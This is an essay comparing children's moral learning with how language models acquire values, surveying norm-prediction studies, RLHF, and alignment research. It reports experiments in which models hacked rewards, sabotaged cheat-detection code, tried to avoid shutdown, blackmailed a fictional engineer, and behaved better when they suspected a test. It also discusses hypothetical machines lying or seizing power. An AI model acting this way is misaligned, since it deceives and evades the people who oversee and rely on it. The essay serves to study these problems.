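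The programs that learned from kitchen games and taxi routes had records of what people did but not of what anyone thought about it. Language models learn from excuses, advice columns, court judgments and novels, which comment on conduct more than they record it. The conduct they do record is unrepresentative, because people write about the man who kept a wallet and not about the thousands who walked past a shop without stealing anything. A learner that relied on crime novels would badly overestimate how common murder is, but would get a fairly good idea of what people think about it.

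### Guessing what Americans think of belching

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with 555 Americans who rated how appropriate it is to do 37 things, such as laughing, belching or reading, in 15 situations, such as a bus or a job interview. Each person rated 50 of the 555 combinations on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers asked the models to estimate the average rating of every combination. GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and every person's ratings were further from the average than that. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer than at least 98% of the people.

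This comparison favors the models, because they were guessing the average while the people were giving their own opinions. If a woman thinks dogs are welcome in church and says so, she has answered correctly, but her answer counts as an error because it differs from the average. Strimling and colleagues argue that people who rate how appropriate an act is are mostly reporting what they think the shared standard is. That is partly true, but asking people to guess the average too would be fairer.

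GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, whereas people rated it at about 6.4, presumably because they thought of hymn books. All four models rated mumbling at the movies much more harshly than people did, although mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. The models also tended to err in the same direction, so checking one model's answer against another's may not reveal a mistake.

A system could predict people's moral opinions accurately without being good at morality. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares this to arithmetic, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger. Morality has no agreed set of correct answers, but people do give up some of their moral opinions on reflection, and a system that predicts their current opinions well may be bad at identifying which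 ones they would give up.

Models seem to do worse outside America. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models matched international surveys poorly, treating most topics as more acceptable, and less disputed between countries, than the surveys showed. However, some of those models were as old as GPT-2, from 2019. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 more recent models in six languages. Changing the language of a question changed the models' verdicts, but didn't reliably bring them closer to the views of that language's speakers. Models generally matched human judgments best in English, even when the judgments came from China. A model can evidently learn a language without learning to judge as its speakers do, whereas a child learns her language and her norms from the same people.

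Models don't seem to keep moral norms separate from other norms either. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) located components that 14 models use for moral judgments. Disabling them reduced the models' preference for the moral answer by a fifth to a quarter, but it affected judgments about other norms at least as much. Some internal signals distinguished moral cases from others, mainly when the question contained a word marking it as moral. This fits Heyes's idea that general abilities can account for much of norm learning, though a language model learns very differently from a child.

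### Three million years of listening

Moral nativists argue that children know more about morality than their experience could have taught them. A language model starts with no built-in moral rules, so its success might seem to refute the nativists.

A language model's success in learning values doesn't show that children learn them the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* gives two reasons for the parallel conclusion about grammar. A model's success shows only that some learner could extract the knowledge from the data, and models train on far more data than children hear. Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, while the largest models train on tens of trillions of words and word fragments. Even at 7 million words a year, a child would need almost three million years to hear 20 trillion.

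Parents don't explain Mikhail's distinction between means and side effects to their children, but philosophers have explained it in print for decades, and their articles are presumably in language models' training data. A model that gives the usual answer about the man on the footbridge may have been trained on more explicit explanations of the distinction than almost any person has received.

Linguists have a cleverer test. They remove every sentence of a certain kind from the training text and check whether the model still learns the construction. If it does, those sentences were not necessary. Someone could try the same with discussions of intentions and side effects, though it would be hard to find many stories that don't involve intentions. Training on less text would also help, because the resulting model would be a much better guide to what children can learn about morality than one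 trained on most of the internet. In the BabyLM competition, models train on only 10 or 100 million words and word fragments, and they still acquire some grammar. The Encyclopedia describes these results as preliminary and encouraging to both sides.

The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro deny that training a language model is learning, and compare it instead to very fast evolution. If they are right, a trained model is more like a newborn than an educated adult, and its moral knowledge corresponds to whatever children are born with, so it can't count against nativism. The comparison is strained for morality, because language models train on millions of written moral verdicts and natural selection had no such data. But it shows how unclear it is which part of a child's life pretraining should correspond to.

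### Learning from ratings

A language model that has only been pretrained will continue a racist rant as readily as a sermon. To make it more like a helpful assistant, developers usually apply *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People read pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to score answers to match these choices. It assumes that raters usually, but not always, prefer the answer with the higher score. The language model then produces many answers, and the training program adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely.

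So developers first infer what the raters value and then train the model to provide it. The inference has the usual weakness, because, as *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out, a single choice between two answers may rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. Suppose a man asks how to read his girlfriend's messages, and a rater prefers the answer that declines to help. She may care about privacy, or may just have found the other answer long-winded. More comparisons would help separate these reasons, but some reasons nearly always go together. For instance, people like answers that agree with them, and in 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

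Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, identify two weaknesses of this kind of training. The good behaviour may not carry over to new settings, and the system can justify its actions only as maximising the reward. They also distinguish doing the right thing from responding to the right reasons. A score based only on the gift would be the same for someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying and someone who gives the same amount to look good, though only the first is responding to the right reasons.

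How widely a learner generalizes from a reward also depends on which actions it already regards as similar. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a robot that is penalized for stealing a sweet. Its owner would want it to avoid similar actions without having to try each one first. In the paper's experiments, simulated learners repeatedly chose among ten actions drawn from a list of 50 and received a reward based on people's moral ratings. Learners that grouped actions more as people do learned faster and chose fewer harmful actions along the way. A child who is told off for taking a sweet already sees that this is more like taking a toy than like eating a sweet. Pretraining may give a language model a similar sense of which actions are alike, and if so, ratings can work only because of that earlier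 learning.

The comparison with children is weaker on why rewards work. A mother's frown affects a child because the child depends on her and wants her approval. In a model's training, the reward is a number that determines how the program adjusts the model, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to wanting approval. A model also has no equivalent of a child's years of family life in which to find out what its raters meant. Even so, experiments since 2025 suggest that rewards convey some message to models as well as strengthening behaviour.

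### How a bad habit spreads

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that wrote computer code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, the model recommended crimes, praised tyrants or said that machines should enslave people. The original model never did this. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior from a narrow task to unrelated ones *emergent misalignment*.

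Betley and colleagues also trained a model on similar code, but in this version the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. This model gave hardly any such answers. The code was just as insecure, so the difference came from what writing it implied about the writer.

Learning to cheat can lead to other bad behaviour in the same way. In 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on about a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting the way its work would be marked on harmless tasks, such as writing poems and short programs. After this training, GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down.

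These models learned from examples that researchers had written for the purpose. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported a similar experiment that used reinforcement learning. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats earned full reward. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in other ways. When they asked it to work on software for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time.

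The researchers then repeated the training with one line of the instructions changed to describe cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. It learned something different from the same act and the same reward. In this respect the reward worked rather like the sweet given to a two-year-old for using the toilet, since its effect depended on how the act was presented.

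One explanation is that training a model on an act also makes it more likely to say and do other things typical of a character who would act that way. Kochanska had a similar idea, that obedient children come to think of themselves as good, but she found only weak support for it. The evidence from models is better in one way, because the researchers could train the same model twice and change a single line, which is impossible when raising a child.

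Changing the instructions may also hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can leave the misconduct in place, so that it reappears when particular contexts trigger it. MacDiarmid and colleagues had a related problem with ordinary training on human feedback, which made their cheating model behave well in conversation, but the model kept misbehaving when it worked on tasks by itself.

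Training on bad rules can have similar effects to training on bad acts. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) started with rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, many of them from people discussing their quarrels on Reddit. They had a language model write a selfish counterpart to each rule, and trained three small models on either the original rules or the selfish ones. They then gave the models dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that managers had interfered in an investigation. After training on the selfish rules, 85% of one model's explanations appealed to self-interest, such as protecting someone's reputation. Another model was affected much less, and about 70% of its explanations still appealed to moral principles.

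A general instruction to be honest and fair reversed the effect. With it, every explanation the researchers checked from the worst-affected model appealed to moral principles. The opposite instruction made the untrained version as selfish as the one trained on selfish rules. These percentages are rough, because each combination of training and instruction had only about 20 explanations. But values that a one-sentence instruction can reverse are far from what psychologists mean by internalisation.

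### Reasons in the curriculum

Anthropic has also trained Claude on written principles since its early versions. According to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*, these used to be a simple list, with items such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. In January 2026 the company replaced the list with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the reasons for most of its instructions. It includes a few absolute prohibitions, because firm rules are predictable and hard to weaken by argument. It leaves other decisions to Claude's judgment, since no list of rules can anticipate every situation.

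Askell and colleagues also worry about what a model might infer from a rule. If they trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone talks about feelings, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might generalise this into caring more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. Hoffman had a similar worry that children whose father shouts at them learn that he is what they need to watch out for. Askell and colleagues concede in the constitution that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

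In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether giving models reasons helps teach them values. They put models into fictional situations that tempt them to do wrong. In one, an AI system that handles a company's email learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Other situations offer the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in such ways 22% of the time on average.

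The researchers then trained copies of it on different material. Some copies learned from thousands of examples in which the assistant faced similar temptations and behaved well. Others learned from examples in which the assistant also discussed the ethics of what it was doing. A third group learned from conversations in which the user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice.

| Training material | Amount (millions of words and fragments) | Misconduct in the tests |
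|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour | about 30 | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same, but more of it | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |
| Advice that nobody had revised to fit the constitution | about 3 | 19% |

Good examples alone clearly did little, even though they closely resembled the tests. It is more surprising that the advice worked, because it used a small fraction of the material and involved no temptation for the assistant. The quality of the advice also mattered, since it made hardly any difference without the final revision.

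The advice-trained model also did better on a broader set of safety tests than models trained on the temptations. Training an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the temptations had mainly improved how it handled those temptations. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

These results resemble Hoffman's claim that explanation works better than control, and the design is stronger than that of most psychological studies. Parke's buzzer experiment lasted only minutes, and most studies of real families are correlational. Kutasov and colleagues could start from identical copies of a model and vary only the lessons.

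Even so, it isn't certain that the reasons caused the result. To produce the answers with ethical reasoning, the researchers told the assistant to be open, respect rules and leave the final decision to humans. The trained model may have picked up those attitudes rather than learned from the arguments. The researchers also didn't test rules given without reasons, so the experiment compares reasons with examples but not with commands. Anthropic designed the method, trained the models and wrote the tests, so it would be good for another company to repeat the work.

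In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail. Many described difficult everyday conversations and narrated the character's thoughts. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Children also hear many moral stories, but they hear them from a caregiver and can ask why a character was bad. According to Grusec and Goodnow, a child also has to accept what she hears, and she can refuse. A model in training has no comparable chance to object before the program adjusts it.

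### Knowing the rule and keeping it

After training the models on the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues asked them both "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" The answers about Claude were closer to the constitution. Similarly, a child might know what her mother thinks about hitting but have a slightly different view of her own. The models were also more likely to do wrong when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude, so their good behaviour depended partly on the name.

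In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), researchers put 1,296 questions to six models about someone who witnesses a crime committed by anyone from a stranger to a family member. They asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or whether the model would. The models nearly always said that reporting was right, but predicted that people would often protect those close to them. They mostly gave the same answer about what they would do themselves as about what is right.

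The researchers see this as a lack of social sensitivity. It could equally be a virtue, since most people would like a witness to do what she thinks is right. The models' answers also distinguished what people do from what they should do, a distinction children often miss. But none of the models actually reported anything. Their answers only predicted that they would, and people's predictions about their own courage are unreliable too.

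*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found gaps between models' abstract principles and their judgments of concrete cases. Nguyen and colleagues had judges check whether a model's action fitted the rule it had just stated. For one model, action and rule clashed in about 1% of cases before any extra training, and in about 25% after training on the ordinary, decent rules. These figures are uncertain because the judges were themselves language models and agreed only weakly about what counted as a clash.

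A developer can try to close such gaps by training a model to be consistent. *Self-CTRL* (2026) did this by changing the principles a model states, its behaviour, or both. Agreement between the two improved, even for principles that had not come up in training. However, a model can become consistent by abandoning good principles instead of following them, so greater consistency is an improvement only if the behaviour gets better. When the researchers changed the behaviour, they had to add ordinary training to stop the models from refusing every request.

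Kochanska tested internalisation by leaving toddlers alone with forbidden toys. A similar test is difficult to run on language models, because they can often distinguish tests from real work. In September 2025, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research reported on training two models to reason about written principles against deception. In tests, the rate at which one of the models, o3, secretly broke rules or hid information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also remarked more often that they were probably in a test, and they behaved worse when the researchers suppressed such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

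When a model does something it had no permission to do, that act alone doesn't show whether the model misread the limits or could have stated them correctly and went beyond them anyway.

This distinction matters even more for a developer than for a parent. A girl who ignores limits has brothers and classmates with different faults, who will complain about hers. Piaget thought children learn much of their morality from such quarrels. A language model has no such peers during training, and thousands of copies of it may later run at once. The copies can check one another's work, but they are likely to miss the faults they share.

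## Would a machine need built-in moral motives?

A person can know a norm without caring about it. Callous children mostly know the rules but lack some of the concern for others that most children seem to be born with. If teaching and sanctions work only because people already have motives like this concern, a machine without such motives might learn every norm its makers wanted and be as indifferent to those norms as a callous child. In that case, its makers would have to build the motives in.

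Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has worked out a detailed version of this argument. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines a machine that learns the way the brain does and could soon outdo people at almost everything. So far it pursues its rewards ruthlessly, lying and cheating when that helps. Byrnes asks what its makers should reward instead.

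### A part that learns and a part that rewards

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the brain has a reward function, much as a learning program does. He divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, starts out more or less blank and acquires everything a person knows. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify. It makes food pleasant when a person is hungry and makes injury unpleasant.

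Byrnes thinks that small circuits in the steering subsystem also produce social motives. Two of them matter most for morality:

- *Sympathy reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend feels good, and unpleasant to think that she feels bad.
- *Approval reward* does the same when the friend's feelings are about oneself, so it is pleasant when she seems impressed and unpleasant when she seems disappointed.

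He argues that pride and norm-following come from approval reward. Suppose a girl shares her lunch and her friend beams at her. Later, imagining the friend's reaction gives her some of the same pleasure, even when the friend is away. In time she comes to think of herself as generous and likes living up to it. If the people she admires despise queue-jumpers, she will be ashamed to jump a queue even in a town where nobody knows her. On this account, she was born with the approval reward, and through it she learned to take pride in being generous and internalised the norm against queue-jumping.

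It is less obvious why she would punish other people who jump queues. One reader objected that punishing wins approval only where people already see it as a sign of good values, so approval reward can't explain how punishment began. Byrnes accepted the point and suggested that punishment began with ordinary conflicts. If two sisters want different dinners, each gets angry with the other for standing in her way. Onlookers learn that people get angry about what they care about, so a girl can then show that she values honesty by getting angry with a liar. This explanation is plausible, but he had to add it to the theory after the objection.

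### How genes could pick out another person

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics hurts because it seems to imply that he is stupid. He learned about Rita, politics and insinuation during his own life, and his genes could not have specified in advance which neurons would represent them. Byrnes uses the term *symbol grounding problem* for the question of how the remark can still trigger an inborn reaction, and he proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

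The solution starts with crude detectors in the brainstem. One responds to anything that scuttles like a spider, including some centipedes. Others respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking, and switch on a signal that Byrnes labels "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species).

Learning then extends these reactions. When the spider detector responds, the brain associates whatever the person is thinking about with alarm, so that eventually the words "there's a spider behind you" are enough to cause alarm. The detector also draws the person's attention to the spider. Otherwise, a man who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared might learn to fear her. Through the same kind of learning, the thought of an absent friend comes to trigger the signal for another person.

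The brain also has to register what the other person feels. Over the years it learns to connect its concepts of feelings with its own bodily states, such as stress with a pounding heart. Byrnes suggests that when the signal for another person comes on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. If his boss, Zoe, looks tense, her appearance activates his concept of stress. The steering subsystem then receives the signals for stress and for another person together. It has no information about who Zoe is or what worries her, but this combination normally occurs only when somebody else seems stressed, so genes can attach a reward or a penalty to it.

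In simplified form, the reward is

*f* × *a* × *p*,

where *p* is how pleased the other person seems (negative if she seems displeased), *a* is how important the encounter feels, and *f* runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. Take some invented numbers. A boss he quite likes (*f* = 0.5) who looks pleased (*p* = 1) in an important meeting (*a* = 4) gives him a reward of 2. An equally likeable neighbour in a casual chat (*a* = 1) gives him 0.5. An enemy (*f* = −0.5) who is suffering (*p* = −1) gives him a positive reward too, which is why people sometimes enjoy a rival's misfortune.

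Approval reward needs no extra circuit. The brain's signal for another person is strongest when that person makes eye contact or says hello, and at such moments their feelings are usually about the person they are looking at. So we mostly learn to like it when people feel good *about us*. Someone who hardly notices people in the background but reacts strongly to eye contact would end up wanting to be admired more than wanting others to be happy.

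Byrnes would keep *f* positive in a machine so that the machine never enjoys anyone's pain, but he is unsure whether a machine that has never felt spite could recognise it in people. Programmers could let the machine watch a lot of video, then find its internal concepts of emotions and label them. Software can already detect faces and voices.

### How much of this is neuroscience?

The best-supported part of Byrnes's account in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is that animals have inborn circuits for dealing with their own kind. Rodent studies have found groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that produce social behaviour. Byrnes says he becomes less confident as his account goes on, and he calls the circuit for compassion and spite speculative and at best oversimplified. Nobody has found its neurons, and he can only guess where they are. He cites a 2014 study in which rats freed trapped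 rats only if they felt friendly towards them, but he says a simpler mechanism could explain such behaviour, such as rats simply finding another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

Even his starting point is disputed. He acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists think some concepts are innate. If they are right, genes could attach rewards to those concepts directly, and much of the puzzle about Rita would disappear.

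The theory is also still changing. The preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* reached its third version in May 2026. A month later Byrnes added a notice to an older essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading.

Engineers could use the design even if the brain doesn't work this way. But they would then have less reason to choose it, because its main attraction is that something like it already works in people.

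### Bees, teddy bears and people

A machine with sympathy would still need to direct it at the right beings. It might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria, or it might spend resources trying to make teddy bears happy. Byrnes thinks people's detectors for human faces and voices reliably lead them to care about their families and not about bacteria, but don't settle whether they care about many of the beings in between. For example, some people care about flies, and some think of bees as little automatons until their friends start to care about bees. People also avoid thinking about someone else's suffering when it is too unpleasant, so a machine that finds sympathy painful might learn to stop noticing people in pain.

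Byrnes leans towards tuning the detectors to people only. Animals would then do well to the extent that people want them to, and he thinks people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice. But treating farm animals well requires some sacrifice, which is one reason so many of them live badly. A machine built this way would adopt people's view of animals and have no sympathy of its own that might lead it to question that view.

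### Honesty among equals

For a long time, Byrnes could not decide whether approval reward would keep a machine honest once it was far more powerful than the people around it. He presents the problem as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist thinks that approval reward is largely a wish for admiration. This wish usually makes people behave decently, because others can find out what they have done and shame them for it. But a machine that wanted admiration and could do anything would brainwash people into adoring it. Even honesty may depend on the risk of exposure. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A sufficiently clever machine could think of lies that nobody would discover, so it would have no reason to imagine being caught. The pessimist concludes that approval reward makes people cooperate when they are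 roughly equal in power, and that it can't be expected to do more.

The optimist replies that people also care about what kind of person they are, whatever the consequences. Some try to act in a way that Jesus, or even a favourite cartoon character, would approve of. The cartoon character doesn't exist, so they can't be doing it to win the character's favour. Byrnes also finds, on closer inspection, that his own honesty doesn't fit the pessimist's story. He dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he will happily contradict people in public and let them think less of him, as long as he is sure he is right. He seems to be protecting his pride in being honest and correct.

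The pessimist answers that such pride may last only if real people correct it now and then. People without company tend to go off the rails, and so do people with unchecked power. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who ran Singapore for about 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. (The opponents whom his government imprisoned without trial might disagree.)

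A machine that keeps learning from people's approval will eventually find ways to get approval without deserving it. If it stops learning from approval, the world and its own ideas will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Byrnes thinks people face the same dilemma, and he has no solution to it.

People returned lost wallets whether or not there were cameras, which gives the optimist some support. But a receptionist with a stranger's wallet is not much more powerful than the stranger. Byrnes's evidence about honesty is one unusually scrupulous man's introspection. Neither is much evidence about how a machine would behave if nobody could punish it.

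### The wine lover's pride

Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they arise in the right way. His example is Bob, who is proud of knowing about wine. Bob may have taken up wine because people he admires are keen on it. Or he may simply have loved wine first, then come to admire other people who love it, and then to take pride in being like them.

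A machine that learned honesty the way Bob learned from his friends would probably learn to seem honest instead. The answers its trainers approved of would all seem honest. Seeming honest is also easier to learn, because people react to how honest an answer seems.

Byrnes therefore hopes to use the other route, making the machine dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. It might then admire people who get things right and explain them clearly, and become proud of doing the same. He describes such a machine as a truth-seeking, disagreeable nerd, rather like himself. Its job would be to work out how to protect the world from more dangerous machines and to discuss the options with people.

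This plan is ingenious, but many steps separate disliking confusion from never telling a lie. Plenty of people love solving puzzles and still lie easily. Byrnes also isn't sure how people go from enjoying something to taking pride in it. He says he expects the plan to fail, but prefers it because the others he can think of seem worse.

One reader of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggested that a machine needn't care about people if it is cautious enough. Drawing on work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, he argued that a very risk-averse machine would rather take a modest payment for helping people than gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied with an example in which somebody else is about to release a machine that will destroy everyone, including the cautious machine. The cautious machine can seize control, which works half the time, or give people honest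 advice, which they may ignore. Failure is equally bad for it either way, but success is better if it is in control. So however cautious it is, it can prefer honest advice only if people are more likely than not to take it. If it gets paid for advice that merely sounds good, it may prefer to give that. Caution can't replace honesty in this case, although it might be enough when the stakes are lower.

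### When good intentions outweigh honesty

Too much sympathy could also do harm. A machine that cared only about how people feel might strap everyone down and give them heroin. Byrnes relies on approval reward to prevent this, because it would make the machine take pride in respecting people's wishes and following their norms.

But the machine would then have two conflicting kinds of motive. His pessimist fears that the wish for a result will eventually outweigh the other. Instead of breaking the norm against drugging people, the machine might shift public opinion a little each year until the norm was gone. His optimist answers that a machine proud of its integrity would notice that it was doing this and disapprove. The optimist adds that a machine with very strong sympathy would drug everyone and one with very weak sympathy would ignore how people feel, so at some level in between it should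 care about people but still respect them.

That last argument may not hold, because the right setting may depend on how much the machine can do. Suppose that the machine loses 10 units of pride when it lies, and that each person it makes happier is worth 0.01 units. It won't tell a lie that would please 500 people, which is worth only 5 units, but it will tell one that would please a million, which is worth 10,000. If each person's happiness counted for less, the machine would still lie when the lie pleased enough people. It would always stay honest only if its shame also grew with the number of people it deceived, or if it refused to lie whatever the benefit.

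People seem to work more like this, at least over the short term. Hardly anyone would force a stranger into a machine that produced endless pleasure. But few people have ever had the chance to make a million others happy with one lie, so there is little evidence of how they would act in such a case.

### Could general learning be enough?

The philosopher Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, starts from what babies have to learn. A baby depends on the people around her, so she needs to predict what they will do. To predict well, she has to work out what they want and believe. By nine months she can tell what someone is trying to do. Later she understands that other people's wishes and beliefs may differ from her own.

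Railton compares a child learning about her social world to an animal looking for food. The animal does better with a map of the whole area than with a record of what lies to its left and right, and the child gradually builds a picture that isn't centred on herself. He points out that moral judgment needs such a picture. To judge an act, she has to represent how it affects other people, including those who don't matter to her, and whether the person who did it meant to.

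He also thinks a learner must start with trust. A baby who refused to rely on her eyes until she had proof that they worked could never get that proof. If she refused to rely on other people, she would lose most of what they could teach her. So being ready to cooperate is part of being able to learn, and toddlers show this readiness when they help strangers or share what they have won together. If this is right, engineers might not be able to remove moral sensitivity from a very intelligent machine without damaging its intelligence.

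Brain scans fit Railton's view that moral judgment uses general abilities. When people make moral judgments, they rely heavily on a brain network that also handles memory, imagining the future and working out what others think. The scans also fit Byrnes's theory, because he too thinks people learn to make moral judgments. In his theory, the inborn part is a few small groups of brain cells that make some outcomes matter to a person.

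Railton says that a machine could understand people without sharing their feelings, provided that it gives their goals weight in their own right. The weak point in his argument is that a model of people's goals doesn't supply that weight. A burglar who has studied a family's habits has an excellent model of what they want, and he uses it to decide when to break in. The toddlers Railton describes do give other people's goals this weight, because they want to help, and this desire may well be one of the inborn motives that Byrnes is trying to explain.

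Railton has two replies. The first is that psychopaths tend to be impulsive and bad at foreseeing harm even to themselves, which suggests that caring and thinking are connected. The second is that manipulative people can benefit from a community that trusts its members but couldn't build one. The first reply is weaker than it looks. Byrnes attributes the impulsiveness to low arousal, which makes psychopaths bored and eager for thrills, and a machine could lack sympathy without being bored. The second reply is better, and it fits the example of self-driving cars, which would all learn faster if they pooled their data. But it gives a machine a reason to cooperate only while it still needs the other members of the community.

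Railton also thinks people could negotiate with machines that have no feelings, as they do with companies and governments. That seems right when each side has something to offer and something to lose, and companies mostly keep their contracts. But a company might break its contracts if no court could enforce them, so negotiation has the same problem with unequal power as approval reward.

General learning may produce some concern for others as well as moral understanding. USC Dornsife reports a study in which people came to care more about someone whose happiness had coincided with their own rewards, and continued to care after the rewards stopped. This gives some support to the idea that a machine could learn to care. But the participants could presumably feel for others before the study began, so it shows how people can come to care about a new person, not how they first become able to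 care.

### Learning Bedouin customs from outside

Others would rely more on culture. One writer on an online forum proposed the term *natural value learning* for methods in which people teach a machine much as they teach children. A household robot might clear away a plate while someone is still eating, see the person's annoyance, and learn to wait. The writer suspected that people convey much of what they know about right and wrong in such moments, and that much of it would be lost if they scored strange examples on a screen instead.

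Byrnes replied that a child's own motives determine which teaching has an effect. Byrnes's parents told him that downloading music illegally was theft. His friends thought it was fine, so he did it and didn't tell his parents. He also wanted to wear clothes that were far too big for him because his friends did.

Byrnes was also less worried than the forum writer about how the teaching is done. People usually learn Bedouin customs by growing up as Bedouins, but an adult who moves in with the Bedouin can also learn them quite well, and someone who reads books and watches videos can learn a fair amount. He thought that if a machine wanted to follow the local norms, it could find out what they are in any of these ways.

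The writer answered that a machine with that wish would already have the right values, so Byrnes was assuming the problem away. Byrnes distinguished wanting to follow London's norms, whatever they turn out to be, from wanting to follow 500 particular rules. A machine with the general wish would still have to learn the rules, but could do so by itself. He is right, and the general wish is also more useful, because norms change. But the writer is right that somebody still has to produce the wish.

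The Bedouin example doesn't show where the wish comes from either. An adult who moves to the desert has cared since childhood what the people around her think. That could have come from an inborn drive, from years of smiles and frowns, or from both. An anthropologist who has only read about Bedouin hospitality may be able to describe every duty of a host without feeling obliged to perform any of them.

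A presidential column for the Association for Psychological Science points out that people have always had to produce new minds, their children, that share their values but can also reject them. It credits the intelligence of care and says that caregivers "somehow" manage it. Byrnes and the forum writer disagree about how this happens. Another participant in their discussion said he wouldn't trust any human being with the powers such a machine might have. If he is right, copying human upbringing or human drives isn't enough.

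### Experiments that would separate the two views

Byrnes suggests starting with the face detectors and following their connections to find the cells that signal another person. If researchers found such cells in rats and switched them off, he should expect the rats to stop helping companions they like, even if the rats could still recognise those companions and predict their behaviour. If helping and predicting always failed together, that would support Railton's view.

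A test with machines would be more direct. Researchers could put two copies of a learning program into the same simulated community. One would get a social reward when others seemed happy, and the other would be rewarded only for satisfying its curiosity and doing its own tasks. Both should learn to cooperate as long as the others could refuse to help them. The researchers would then make both copies so powerful that they no longer needed anyone. If the copy without the social reward still treated the others well, general learning would seem to be enough. If only the copy with the social reward did, Byrnes would have a good case for building motives in, and if neither did, his pessimist would be right.

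It is less clear what this means for today's language models. Byrnes is thinking of a machine that starts out blank and becomes capable mainly by learning what earns rewards. A language model starts by predicting what people write, and he accepts that it absorbs culture this way without having to want to. It can therefore behave like a considerate person without anything resembling approval reward, at least as long as it keeps imitating considerate people.

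Training with rewards complicates this. Byrnes thinks that if someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would end up wanting to be noticed following rules. But in the experiment where a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, one line of instructions changed what the model learned from the same rewards. The model could understand that line because it had already learned from people's writing what permission is. A learner starting from nothing could not have understood it, so predictions about such learners may be too pessimistic for this model. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's good behavior is poor evidence about how a machine that never learned from people would behave.
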